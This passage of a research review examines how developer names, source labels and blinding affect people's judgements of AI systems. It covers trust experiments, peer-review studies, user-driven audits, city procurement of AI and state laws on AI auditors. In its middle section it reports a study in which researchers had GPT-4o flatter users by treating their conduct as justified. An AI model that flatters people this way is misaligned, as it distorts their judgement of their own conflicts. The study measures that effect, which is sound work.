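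The kind of trust the Singapore experiment measured is less clear. Prissé and colleagues class transparency as part of a company's ability, along with data quality and reliability, but participants may well have read "provides full explanations" as a sign of honesty. In that case, both of the statements that mattered most were about intentions. But if participants took it as a sign that the company understands its own technology, skill also mattered a great deal.

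Liu and colleagues report another result about the two kinds of trust, which they offer only as a hypothesis. Among people who debated surveillance with the "Chinese" model, those with more trust in its skill moved further towards its position, while those with more trust in its intentions moved less. The researchers suggest that a foreign AI that seems sincere may also seem sincerely loyal to its makers. They found this pattern in a group of only about 110 people, after their planned explanation had failed. Two closely related ratings can also easily get opposite signs in the same regression.

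### Why the accusation seemed to matter more than the label

The accusation of partisan bias clearly reduced persuasion, but the Chinese label did not detectably reduce it. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues tested the label on too few people. If the label had cut the average shift they observed by 28%, as the accusation did, the difference would have been 2.9 points, or about 0.17 standard deviations. With groups of 181 and 222 people, they had only about a 38% chance of finding a significant difference of that size, so the label could have been as damaging as the accusation without their detecting it.

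If the accusation really was more damaging, the most likely reason is that it gave people a reason to doubt the specific arguments they were about to hear. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants read that ChatGPT leaned against their party on economic issues, and then argued with it about economics. The general notice about bias had no such effect. By contrast, it is not obvious why a Chinese company would want to change Americans' minds about whether social media makes people stupid. Liu and colleagues accept that their label might have mattered more in a debate about trade or Taiwan. They also suggest that many Americans feel less hostile to China than to the opposing political party.

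In *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, Cheng (2026) did find that threatening messages about foreign technology made people feel significantly less positive about a foreign AI system. In a separate experiment, Cheng attributed the same model to the participants' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community, and concluded that people judge AI partly by its geopolitical identity. This seems to conflict with the weak effects of nationality in the American experiment, but Cheng's seminar abstract gives no effect sizes, so the two results may be compatible.

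DiscoveryAI and ZhengheAI were fictional, so participants knew only what they read about them in one paragraph. ChatGPT has a real reputation, and Zhang and Dafoe found that Americans trust some companies more than others. Familiarity could make an accusation more or less effective. Someone who already distrusts OpenAI may take the accusation as confirmation, while someone who has used ChatGPT happily for two years may ignore it.

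A developer's name might affect people's judgments of a chatbot's safety or honesty more than it affects persuasion, because people can weigh its arguments for themselves but cannot check whether it keeps their conversations private. Liu and colleagues' results fit this, since the label changed trust in intentions but had no clear effect on persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results fit it less well, because their stronger warning reduced persuasion by 0.22 standard deviations and trust in chatbots by only 0.10, although the trust question was about chatbots in general.

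These explanations are hard to separate because the two experiments differ in all these respects. A single experiment could separate them, for example by independently varying whether participants are told that the developer is American or Chinese and whether it has no stated interest in the topic or an obvious one, then measuring both trust and persuasion.

### How many people an experiment needs

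Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, which they call 80% power. For a comparison of two equal groups at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the true difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. A difference of 0.26 requires 15.7 / 0.0676, or about 232 people per group, and a difference of 0.1 requires about 1,570.

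| True difference | People per group | An effect of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 232 | Chinese label on trust in intentions |
| 0.22 | 324 | Stronger partisan warning on persuasion |
| 0.17 | 543 | A 28% cut in persuasion in the study by Liu and colleagues |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | Stronger partisan warning on trust in chatbots |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | Gap between the two partisan warnings |

Liu and colleagues' sample was slightly too small to reliably detect even an effect as large as the one they found. In small studies, only differences that happen to come out large reach significance, so published estimates tend to be too high. If the label's true effect on trust in intentions is 0.15, a repeat of the experiment would need about 700 people per group to detect it reliably.

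Asking people for their opinion both before and after the experiment reduces the number of people needed. If the earlier answers explain half of the variation in the later ones, half as many people are enough. DiGiuseppe and Robison assumed they would explain half when they planned for 500 people per group, which would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15. Earlier opinions and the choice of topic actually explained only 16% of the variation, but both partisan warnings had effects larger than 0.15.

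### Real developers' names on identical answers

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people judge identical answers under the names of several real systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) swaps three of these names, but the judges are language models. Nobody seems to have had lay people audit a system from identical evidence under different developers' names and give a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe" either, though such work may exist under another description.

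*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) comes fairly close to varying what people are told about the developer. In July 2025, the researchers showed 1,502 Americans health advice about cholesterol, chest discomfort and egg freezing, attributed to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. People found the advice more credible from the human nurse than from either AI. Whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much as the source, and sometimes more. People who were sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent than other participants did.

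This design cannot isolate the effect of OpenAI's reputation, because ChatGPT differed from the AI nurse both in having a brand and in being a general-purpose system rather than a specialized one. Prissé and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Frank and Otterbring that used real companies and found that consumers who trusted a company more were more willing to adopt its AI services. As with the surveys, good experiences with a company's products could explain both the trust and the willingness to adopt.

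An experiment with five real names would need 5 × 1,570 = 7,850 people to detect differences of 0.1. Five names make ten possible pairs, and testing all ten raises the risk of a false alarm. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by ten, which increases the total to about 13,300 people. The experiment would need fewer people if each person rated answers under several names. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.5, about 785 people are enough to compare one pair of names, instead of 3,140 in separate groups. But participants who see the names change may guess the purpose of the experiment and try to appear impartial.

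The choice of answers and questions would matter as much as the number of participants. The experiment should include both mediocre and excellent answers. It should also ask about qualities that participants can check on the screen, not just safety or honesty, to help separate bias from reasonable use of a developer's record.

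## Experiments that hide, show or swap the source of a text

Hiding the developer's name seems an obvious way to stop it influencing people's judgements of an AI system. Researchers have tested this idea on other kinds of source by hiding, showing or swapping labels that present a text as human or AI work, and by removing authors' names from scientific papers. These experiments are only indirect evidence about AI developers, because learning that an AI wrote a text is different from learning which company's AI wrote it. But they measure how much naming a source can change people's judgements of the same text, and what happens when the source is hidden.

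### Literary style under true and false names

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 passages from the English translation of a 1947 book by the French writer Raymond Queneau, which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own version of each passage. In spring 2025, 556 people each saw five pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched the intended style. One group saw no author names, another saw the correct names, and a third saw the names swapped.

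| | Chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| No names | 55.3% |
| True names | 47.8% |
| Swapped names | 61.5% |

GPT-4's passages gained 13.7 percentage points when they carried Queneau's name instead of GPT-4's. The average of the two results with names is 54.7%, almost the same as the result without names. Hiding the names therefore seems to have removed their influence here and left people's preference between the texts, as intended. People who saw no names also took longer to decide (about 116 seconds, against about 90), which fits the idea that readers use a name as a shortcut.

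The labels read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so part of the effect may come from a published author's prestige rather than a preference for human authors. Haverals and Martin tested plainer labels only with AI evaluators. A choice between two passages also cannot show whether the human label helped one or the AI label hurt the other.

In an experiment summarised by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2023), people rated AI-produced content above human-produced content when they did not know the source, and the gap narrowed when they did. The researchers attribute this mainly to favouritism towards humans, not to aversion to AI. If developers' names work the same way, hiding them would mostly lower the ratings of admired firms' systems.

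One of Queneau's styles is a lipogram, here a text without the letter "e". GPT-4's attempt contained nine e's. When it was correctly labelled as GPT-4's, 12 of 31 people still chose it, compared with 6 of 33 when it carried Queneau's name. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that a respected name made people more likely to choose a text that broke a rule they could check.

Haverals and Martin gave the same task to 13 language models. The names influenced the models more than they influenced people, so replacing a human panel with models would have increased the bias in this task. The models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time without names, 29.8% with true names and 64.1% with swapped names, a difference of 34.3 points between swapped and true names. The plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" produced a similar bias. The models were also more lenient toward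 GPT-4's faulty lipogram under the human name, choosing it in 23 of 36 runs instead of 11 of 38.

Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, also found that people consistently gave creative writing lower ratings when they believed an AI had produced it, across 16 experiments with 27,491 people. According to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, telling people that a human had used AI as a tool did not reduce this effect, and the best explanation for the lower ratings was that people saw the writing as less authentic. Some readers value a poem partly because a person meant it, so rating AI writing lower is not necessarily a mistake. However, authorship is not relevant to whether a passage matches a style, which is the question Haverals and Martin asked.

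### Answers to everyday questions

People have less reason to care who wrote an explanation of why insects fly into lights. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) took 25 questions of this kind from the websites Quora and Stack Overflow. They paired a human answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama, and asked 846 people to choose between the answers in up to five pairs. About half could see which answer came from an AI.

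Despite the paper's title, users who knew the source still preferred AI answers to human ones, choosing them 67% of the time, compared with 71% among users who could not see the source. Length may partly explain this preference, since the human answers averaged 1,515 characters and each model's averaged between 1,854 and 2,265.

The evidence for even this small change is weaker than Parshakov and colleagues suggest, because each person's four or five choices are probably not independent. Their margins of error account for similarities between choices made by people of the same gender, but not between choices made by the same person. If all the choices were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. If each person's choices had a correlation of 0.2, that figure would rise to about 7%, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

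The experiment used models from four developers, but its reported results don't include a separate disclosure effect for each, so they can't show whether people reacted differently to Claude than to Llama.

### Labels that readers miss

A label can matter only if people read it. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a German sample that matched the adult population in age, gender and education. The main analysis covered 774 of the 828 participants, leaving out 54 who said the researchers should not use their data. Each person read one short ChatGPT text about diets, supplements or snacks. Half of them also saw this line below the text: "Note: This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

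The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the five ratings: trustworthiness, interest, comprehensibility, willingness to follow the advice and willingness to pass it on. On a seven-point scale, average trustworthiness was 5.21 with the note and 5.38 without it, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations (95% interval −0.01 to 0.28). When the researchers included the 54 people who had asked to be left out, the difference was 0.15 and just reached significance (p = 0.03). These results make a large effect on trust unlikely, but a small one is possible.

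Among people whose text carried the note, 58.5% later said there had been no mention of who wrote the text. Some may have seen the note and forgotten it, because they were asked after giving their ratings and summarising the text in a message to a friend. Only 17 of the 569 people who wrote a message mentioned AI.

When many readers miss a source note, the average difference can understate its effect on those who see it. If the note lowered trust only among the 41.5% who reported seeing a source, an average difference of 0.14 would mean a difference of about 0.14 / 0.415 = 0.34 among those people. König and colleagues compared people who noticed the source with those who didn't and found no significant difference in trust. Those who noticed were somewhat less willing to share the text (3.34 against 3.83). But people who correctly identified the AI source also had more education and knew more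 about nutrition, so something other than the note may explain the difference in willingness to share.

This partly explains why such experiments seem to disagree. Liu and colleagues included only participants who remembered the label, so their results suit someone organising a panel whose members will certainly see the names. König and colleagues included all participants, which makes their results more useful to a regulator considering mandatory labels.

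A nutrition scientist had also checked all the texts for accuracy, so the experiment cannot show how the note would affect readers' judgment of an inaccurate text. No participant saw a text attributed to a prestigious source. König and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment on vaccination texts by Beckmann, Link and Bachl (2025), in which people rated a text more highly with an expert's label than with an AI label or no label. Like the MIT brief, this suggests that an admired source raises ratings more than an AI label lowers them.

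### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

Even a prominent warning may change what people think of an AI system without changing how it affects them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified.

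One group saw no banner, while the others saw one above the chat throughout. The simplest banner said only that the chatbot was AI and not human. A stronger one warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong, and the strongest added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The plain banner had no detectable effect, perhaps because people already knew they were talking to a machine. The two warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's moral qualities by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and both lowered ratings of its objectivity by 0.11. But they did not reliably make people less sure they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise and make amends.

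The warnings' effects on perception and influence differ less than the paper's title suggests. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.11 for objectivity. The 95% intervals for the first two figures extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. They therefore cannot rule out a meaningful effect on this belief. The evidence against a meaningful effect is stronger for willingness to make amends, which the strongest warning could have increased by 0.09 at most.

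In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning about partisan bias clearly did make ChatGPT less persuasive. One possible reason for the difference is that their participants could resist by defending what they already believed, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' participants had to doubt a chatbot that was taking their side. The practical lesson for anyone who collects verdicts on AI systems is that an evaluator can rate a chatbot as biased and still be influenced by its advice.

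### Whether expertise protects against reputation

If people rely on authors' names only because they cannot judge the work itself, specialists who can read the full text should ignore the names. Peer review, in which researchers assess one another's papers before publication, is a good way to test this because reviewers can see who wrote the paper in single-blind review but not in double-blind review.

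*Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) compared reviewers who could see authors' names with reviewers who could not at WSDM, a computer-science conference on web search and data mining. In an earlier version of the paper, *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017), seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from a top university and 2.10 for papers from a top company. A paper with a 50% chance of a positive review without names would therefore have a chance of about 62%, 61% or 68% with them. The company result is the most relevant to a developer's reputation, because these expert reviewers judged technical work partly by the company it came from.

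The names also influenced which papers reviewers offered to read. Reviewers who could see the names offered to read 22% fewer papers and favoured those from top universities and companies. Similarly, if evaluators choose which AI systems to test from a list of names, they might never test an unknown developer's system.

The reviewers who saw names may sometimes have been right to use them, because famous authors may write papers whose strengths are hard to see in a quick reading. The experiment had no independent measure of each paper's quality. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided comparing different papers by using a single finance manuscript, written by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known young researcher. Both also co-wrote the study.

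According to a summary in *Pandora's Box*, the team asked 3,300 researchers to review the manuscript. When the invitation named only Smith, 38.5% agreed, compared with 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named only Inoua. People who agree because they see a laureate's name may already admire him, which would distort a comparison of their reviews. For the main test, the team therefore used people who had agreed without seeing a name and randomly assigned each of them a version that credited Smith, Inoua or nobody.

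Among reviewers who saw the name of Smith, the laureate, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw the name of Inoua, the novice. The reviewers knew the field and could read the whole manuscript, but their verdicts on the same text still varied widely with the name on it.

These effects are larger than those at the WSDM conference. Compared with anonymity, Smith's name multiplied the odds that a reviewer would not recommend rejection by about 3.1, whereas a famous author's name at WSDM multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63. A Nobel prize is an extreme form of reputation, and reviewers who saw no author's name were almost evenly split on the manuscript, so a name could easily change the outcome. The experiment also used only one manuscript, so it can't measure how much the effect varies between papers.

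Weaker signals of status seem to have weaker effects. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* found little sign that reviewers judging short abstracts favored high-status countries or institutions. A systematic review, *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion*, describes an experiment in which people rated abstracts credited to rich or poor countries on a 0–100 scale. Abstracts credited to rich countries scored 1.35 points higher for strength of evidence, a difference that could be due to chance, and 4.50 points higher for relevance.

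So expertise does not reliably stop reputation from biasing people's judgement, and an organisation cannot solve the problem just by appointing experts to its panel. But none of these experiments gave experts and lay people the same task, so they do not show which group a name affects more.

### What hiding the name cannot do

Information Matters' *Does Double-blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?* compares papers from before and after a computer-science conference switched to double-blind review in 2018. After the switch, ratings for the most cited third of research groups fell moderately, too little to change many acceptance decisions, and ratings for the least cited third did not rise. Other changes over those years may have affected the results.

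Reviewers at that conference also disagreed with each other more once the names were hidden. Information Matters describes this as a loss of reliability, but agreement has little value if it comes from reviewers recognising the same famous name. A panel's blind scores may therefore vary more than its open ones, and the organiser needs more members to get a stable average.

Removing the name from an answer does not always hide its source. Models' answers differ in length, layout and common phrases, and some models name themselves or their maker when they refuse a request. In the answers that Parshakov and colleagues collected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1,854 characters across all 25 questions and Llama 3.1 averaged 2,265, but both varied so much that someone guessing from length alone would be right only about 64% of the time, by a rough estimate that assumes lengths follow a bell curve.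 On the five humanities questions, the averages were 1,186 and 2,218 with much less variation, and the same estimate gives about 94%. Five questions are very few, and newer models will write differently, but a regular user of one chatbot may well recognise its answers.

An organiser can make the systems harder to tell apart by shortening answers or removing headings but, as with adjusting a ranking for length, this may remove a real advantage. A safer check is to ask members to guess the maker of each answer. If there are four systems and members guess right much more than a quarter of the time, the evaluation was not really blind.

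Hiding the developer's name also hides a real track record. *The Peer Review Process* notes that reviewers who know an author can compare a manuscript with that author's earlier work. In the worked example, 90% of firm A's systems and 60% of firm B's were sound. A blind panel that knows it has one system from each firm must start with a 75% chance that each is sound. A lay test that finds no fault then raises both chances to about 83%, whereas a panel that knew the names would reach 93.5% for A's system and 70.6% for B's. For a fault that the panel cannot detect in the answers, blind scoring would make its verdict less accurate.

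Blinding therefore works best for qualities that people can judge from the answer, such as clarity or whether it follows an instruction. To judge qualities the answer doesn't show, the panel also needs the developer's record, but should add it separately and only once.

Anonymity also has to be compulsory. The Living Library's *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* summarises a study of 156,015 submissions to 57 physics journals, which found that more prestigious authors were less likely to hide their names when they had a choice. If AI developers had the same choice, the well-known ones would probably keep their names on, and evaluators would learn to take anonymity as a sign of a little-known firm.

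### A procedure for a panel

A school, charity or council that wants a lay panel to compare AI systems could have the panel score them blind and look at the names later.

1. The organiser puts the same questions to every system, removes names and obvious giveaways from the answers, and shuffles them.
2. Members score each answer alone, guess which system wrote it, and hand in their scores before any discussion.
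3. The organiser reveals the names. Members may change a score if they write down why, and both scores stay on record.
4. For a small random subset of answers, the name that the organiser reveals is false.
5. At the end, the organiser tells members which names were false and discards the scores they gave under them.

Members should agree at the start that the organiser may withhold or alter some information until the end. This general notice is less open than telling them that some of the names will be false, but after that warning they may ignore all the names, and the panel would then learn little about how names normally affect its members.

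The evidence for these steps is uneven. Haverals and Martin, Parshakov and colleagues, and both peer-review teams compared blind judgements with judgements made when names were shown. Haverals and Martin also swapped the names, but their study was about literary passages, not developers. Researchers normally explain the deception afterwards, as Ibrahim and colleagues did.

The third step has less support from these experiments, because they compared groups of people who saw different labels and did not record how one person revises a score when a name appears. Members may stick to their first score to look consistent, which would make the name seem less influential than it is. They may also change a score because they have read the answer again. To allow for the effect of rereading, the organiser can ask members to rescore a few answers without revealing anything, then subtract the average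 change in those scores from the changes that follow a reveal.

The written reasons help separate bias from relevant evidence, such as a past leak of users' conversations that justifies a lower privacy score. But they are not conclusive, because people can be sincerely wrong about what influenced them, as Nisbett and Wilson's students were.

A small panel can detect only large effects of names on its own judgements. A panel would need about 200 choices under true names and 200 under swapped ones to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the 13.7 points in the literary experiment. Ten members could make these choices by judging 40 pairs each. Detecting an effect as small as the one Parshakov and colleagues found would take about 2,600 choices under each condition, or more than 500 per member. A panel that sees no difference between its true-name and false-name scores cannot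 conclude that the names had no influence.

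## Observation of lay audits and of buyers choosing AI systems

Outside experiments, people usually examine an AI system because something has gone wrong or because they have to buy one. Researchers can observe what evidence these people use, but can rarely control that evidence or hide the developer's name. They therefore learn more about how people judge a system than about how much the developer's name affects that judgment.

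### How users find faults

One well-known audit started when a researcher named Madland posted a picture on Twitter of a Zoom call in which Zoom's software had failed to recognise his Black colleague's face and had erased it. Twitter's software then cropped the picture so that only Madland was visible. He posted that too, and other users joined him in testing whose faces Twitter's software would keep.

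*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) compares this case with three others and divides such audits into four steps. A user notices something odd, tells other people, works out and tests a hypothesis with them, and ideally gets the company to fix the fault. Telling others comes before most of the testing, because one odd result could be an accident and it takes many pictures to find a pattern. Some audits end before the last step.

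Specialists had missed the cropping fault. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it, but people used it in ways its staff had not anticipated. Shen and colleagues also cite a team that spent many months reducing gender and racial biases in image-captioning software and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. Recognising that mistake takes no technical knowledge, but a tester has to think of looking for it, and someone who attends a synagogue is more likely to do so.

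Twitter later confirmed that its cropping software favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI standards. Yet one complaint described by Shen and colleagues was about a picture of two women and two men in which the software had cropped out both women's heads. Anyone who thought that picture was typical would have expected a bias towards men. A striking example can therefore be good evidence that a system has a problem but mislead people about what the problem is.

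The results users choose to post can also mislead. Suppose 1,000 people each test an unbiased cropping tool with a picture of one white face and one Black face, and the tool keeps the white face in 500 pictures and the Black face in the other 500. If 20% of those who see the white face kept post the result, but only 5% of the others do, the public sees 100 examples of apparent bias and 25 counterexamples, so the tool seems to favour white faces 80% of the time. To avoid this, users would have to agree on a set of pictures beforehand and report every result.

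Nobody knows how often users' suspicions turn out to be right. Shen and colleagues studied cases that had already attracted attention, which leaves out most false alarms as well as real faults that nobody pursued. In 2022, DeVos and colleagues observed users more directly through diary studies, workshops and think-aloud interviews, according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023). *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) reports that DeVos and colleagues wanted to learn why users are so effective at finding harmful behaviour that formal audits miss. Their research covers how people search for faults and does not give a general success rate.

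The users in Shen and colleagues' four main cases knew whose system they were testing, and sometimes a suspicion about the company led them to their hypothesis. Small business owners, for example, investigated whether the review site Yelp treated businesses worse if they did not buy advertising. Yelp's financial interest was a good reason to look for this bias, but it was not evidence that the bias existed. People who admire a company may never look for such problems, so a lack of complaints about a popular developer is weak evidence that its systems are sound.

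Naming the developer can help get a fault fixed. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that publicly named the companies behind several face-analysis systems. The companies then improved the systems. Keeping the names secret might have made the judgements fairer, but it would have put less pressure on the companies.

### A crowd that ranks faults

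In Alexander and colleagues' study, software found the faults and lay people decided which mattered most. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 play fictional people of different races, gender identities and political views, 20 in each group, and choose between two actions in an everyday situation. In one case, only 25% of "very conservative" characters chose to fill in the census online, while every character in the other political groups did.

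The researchers tested 804 combinations of an activity and a type of group, such as race, and kept 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly. These figures don't measure how common such biases are, because the researchers searched for them deliberately and could have a scenario rewritten up to three times if it showed no difference. With four attempts at the usual 5% significance level, an unbiased model would seem biased in up to 19% of combinations, or about 150 of the 804. Chance could therefore explain some of the 506 cases, but probably not most.

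The biases also appeared in other developers' models. The researchers ran 306 of the cases on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and on Qwen3.8-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the order of the groups was the same in 92.8% and 94.1% of cases, respectively. Someone who assumed that one of these companies' models was free of such biases would probably have been wrong, though the sizes of the biases may differ.

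The researchers then paid 500 American adults to compare the 306 cases two at a time and choose which of the two deserved a bias review more. The participants made 8,010 choices. The instructions mentioned "AI characters" but no developer, so OpenAI's reputation probably had little influence on the results.

Two people comparing the same pair of cases made the same choice only 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. If every pair divided opinion equally, about 62% of people would prefer one case and 38% the other, since 0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 0.53. One person's choice would then match the majority view 62% of the time, while the majority of a panel of 25 would match it about 89% of the time. A large group can therefore have a fairly stable majority opinion even when its members seem to disagree almost at random.

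People's opinions can be stable and still reflect a shared prejudice. In 451 written explanations from 88 participants, people often considered whether the characters' behaviour seemed realistic. In one case, simulated women were more likely than simulated men to set off an alarm at a stranger. One participant objected to the portrayal of women as fearful, while another thought it was accurate. A third participant distrusted a case in which men called their children's caregivers more often than women did, because women are "more attentive to children's needs for sure". Cases about gender identity received the lowest priority overall, even though some showed extreme differences.

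Participants noticed things that a simple measure of bias would miss. They gave higher priority to cases in which every character in a group made the same choice, and this pattern held after the researchers adjusted for the size of the difference between groups. That size was related to priority only for political views. But participants knew that every difference was statistically significant, and they had to choose one case from each pair, so the ranking does not show which biases they considered harmful.

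If people dismiss behaviour that fits their stereotype of a group, they may also dismiss a fault that does not fit their idea of the developer. The study could not test this, because nobody saw a developer's name.

### How cities choose AI products

Buyers face a harder problem than ordinary users because they often have to decide before they can use the product. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Five of the cities could not develop their own AI systems. Cities had to sign a contract before they could use systems that vendors kept behind a paywall, and several employees regretted the terms once harms appeared.

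Cities usually publish their requirements for a large purchase and invite proposals. In one city, ten employees separately scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then met and chose three vendors to give live demonstrations. One criterion was the qualifications of the vendor's project team. Judging the supplier as well as the product is reasonable, but a high opinion of the team can easily affect the scores for the project plan too.

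Demonstrations let the vendor choose what buyers see. Johnson and colleagues found that sales representatives considerably influenced what city staff knew about AI, and that vendors did not volunteer basic information. One city bought a chatbot service without discussing the risk that it would give false answers. Its staff were following a habit from ordinary software, where reviewers check security and ease of use but tend to assume that the program works as designed.

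Some AI tools don't get even this review, because city employees can often buy cheap products on a government payment card and some cities don't check free ones at all. An AI tool's price is a poor guide to its risk, although the spending limits are supposed to direct attention to the riskiest purchases. One employee used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information. Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, partly to catch such products.

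### Figures, certificates and other buyers

The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, tried to get more information from vendors with the AI FactSheet, a form of 23 open questions. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. More than 300 public bodies use the form, but the Coalition mainly checks whether the answers are complete, not whether they are accurate.

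Vendors were much better at explaining what their product was for than at showing that it worked. The researchers gave 16 of the 39 forms full marks for describing the product's uses and limits, but gave 22 the lowest mark on training data. Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, although 18 of those referred to some measure of performance without giving a number. Some vendors answered questions about performance with a business benefit, such as a 70% to 90% reduction in the time needed to write reports. A buyer may want to know this, but it doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

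Even a precise accuracy figure may mean little without details of the test. One vendor claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". If the test had 50 questions, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. With 1,000 questions, the range would be about 88% to 92%. Both ranges apply only to questions like those in the test. A vendor could honestly report 90% after testing its chatbot on simple questions about opening hours, even if the chatbot failed on questions about housing benefit.

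Buyers can't learn much from a blank answer either. More than half of the vendors provided no results, so leaving them out isn't strong evidence of a bad system. These vendors may have had poor results or none, or they may have worried about lawsuits and competitors reading a public document. Kuehnert and colleagues think the forms are more useful for starting a conversation in which the agency can ask what a vague answer means.

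Agencies also rely on certificates, especially ISO standards and SOC 2 reports, in which accountants assess, for example, how a company protects data. These are better evidence than a vendor's own assurances because an outsider has checked something. However, Kuehnert and colleagues point out that there is no comparable certificate for a model's behaviour or bias. An agency that treats a data-security certificate as proof that a chatbot is fair is inferring one quality from evidence of another, as people do when they assume that a skilled developer is honest.

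Buyers also take reassurance from other buyers. Cities learn from each other through informal networks and sometimes adopt another government's existing contract, which Johnson and colleagues call "piggybacking". This saves work, and another city's experience may be the best evidence available. But a vendor with ten government customers may have been properly inspected only once, if the other nine relied on the first. The later customers then add no more evidence than news stories that repeat a developer's announcement. A buyer can ask the other cities whether they tested the system themselves and what they found after using it.

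Long-term customers may not know much about a system. Kuehnert and colleagues cite Brauneis and Goodman's analysis of public-records requests to 42 American agencies, which found that the agencies consistently lacked basic information about the algorithms they used, such as the training data. An agency can tell another buyer whether the vendor is responsive and whether staff like the product, but often can't say whether the product treats residents fairly.

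Neither interview study measured how much a vendor's name affected buyers' choices. Both focused on American local government and recruited partly through personal contacts or an organisation interested in AI governance, so their participants were probably more careful than typical buyers. Hospitals and schools may choose differently, since doctors and teachers can judge some answers for themselves.

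### What the law requires of outside auditors

A buyer who cannot test a system could rely on an independent audit, and two American states passed laws on such audits in 2026. Illinois's SB 315 made it the first state to require independent audits for large developers of the most advanced AI models, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden. California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors but doesn't require any company to hire one. The table compares the two laws.

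| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Large developers must have an audit every year from 2028 | Auditors must register with the state from 2029 |
| Competence | Auditors need demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of such models | The audit team must have the necessary knowledge and skills between them |
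| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result | Auditors may not have interests that would impair their objectivity, audit their own work or seek a job with the company during the audit |
| Access | Auditors get all materials they reasonably need | Auditors get no right of access, but must report important gaps in it |
| Report | The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days | The auditor gives the report to the company |

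The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets auditors see unredacted versions of the documents that a developer publishes, but the developer may make them read materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. The section on access mentions "materials" but not querying the model or inspecting its weights, so auditors and developers may disagree about whether a particular audit requires either.

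The audit also covers less than a lay reader may expect from its name. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including that it follow a safety plan it wrote itself. The plan concerns catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A good report is therefore no evidence that a chatbot gives correct advice about benefits. The audit duty covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models, whereas most of the vendors that Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed had fewer than 50 employees.

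Readers may not see everything the auditor found, because a developer can remove passages to protect trade secrets or security. It must describe and justify the removals as far as those concerns permit. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Officials and the public may therefore have to trust both the auditor's judgement and the developer's decision about what to remove.

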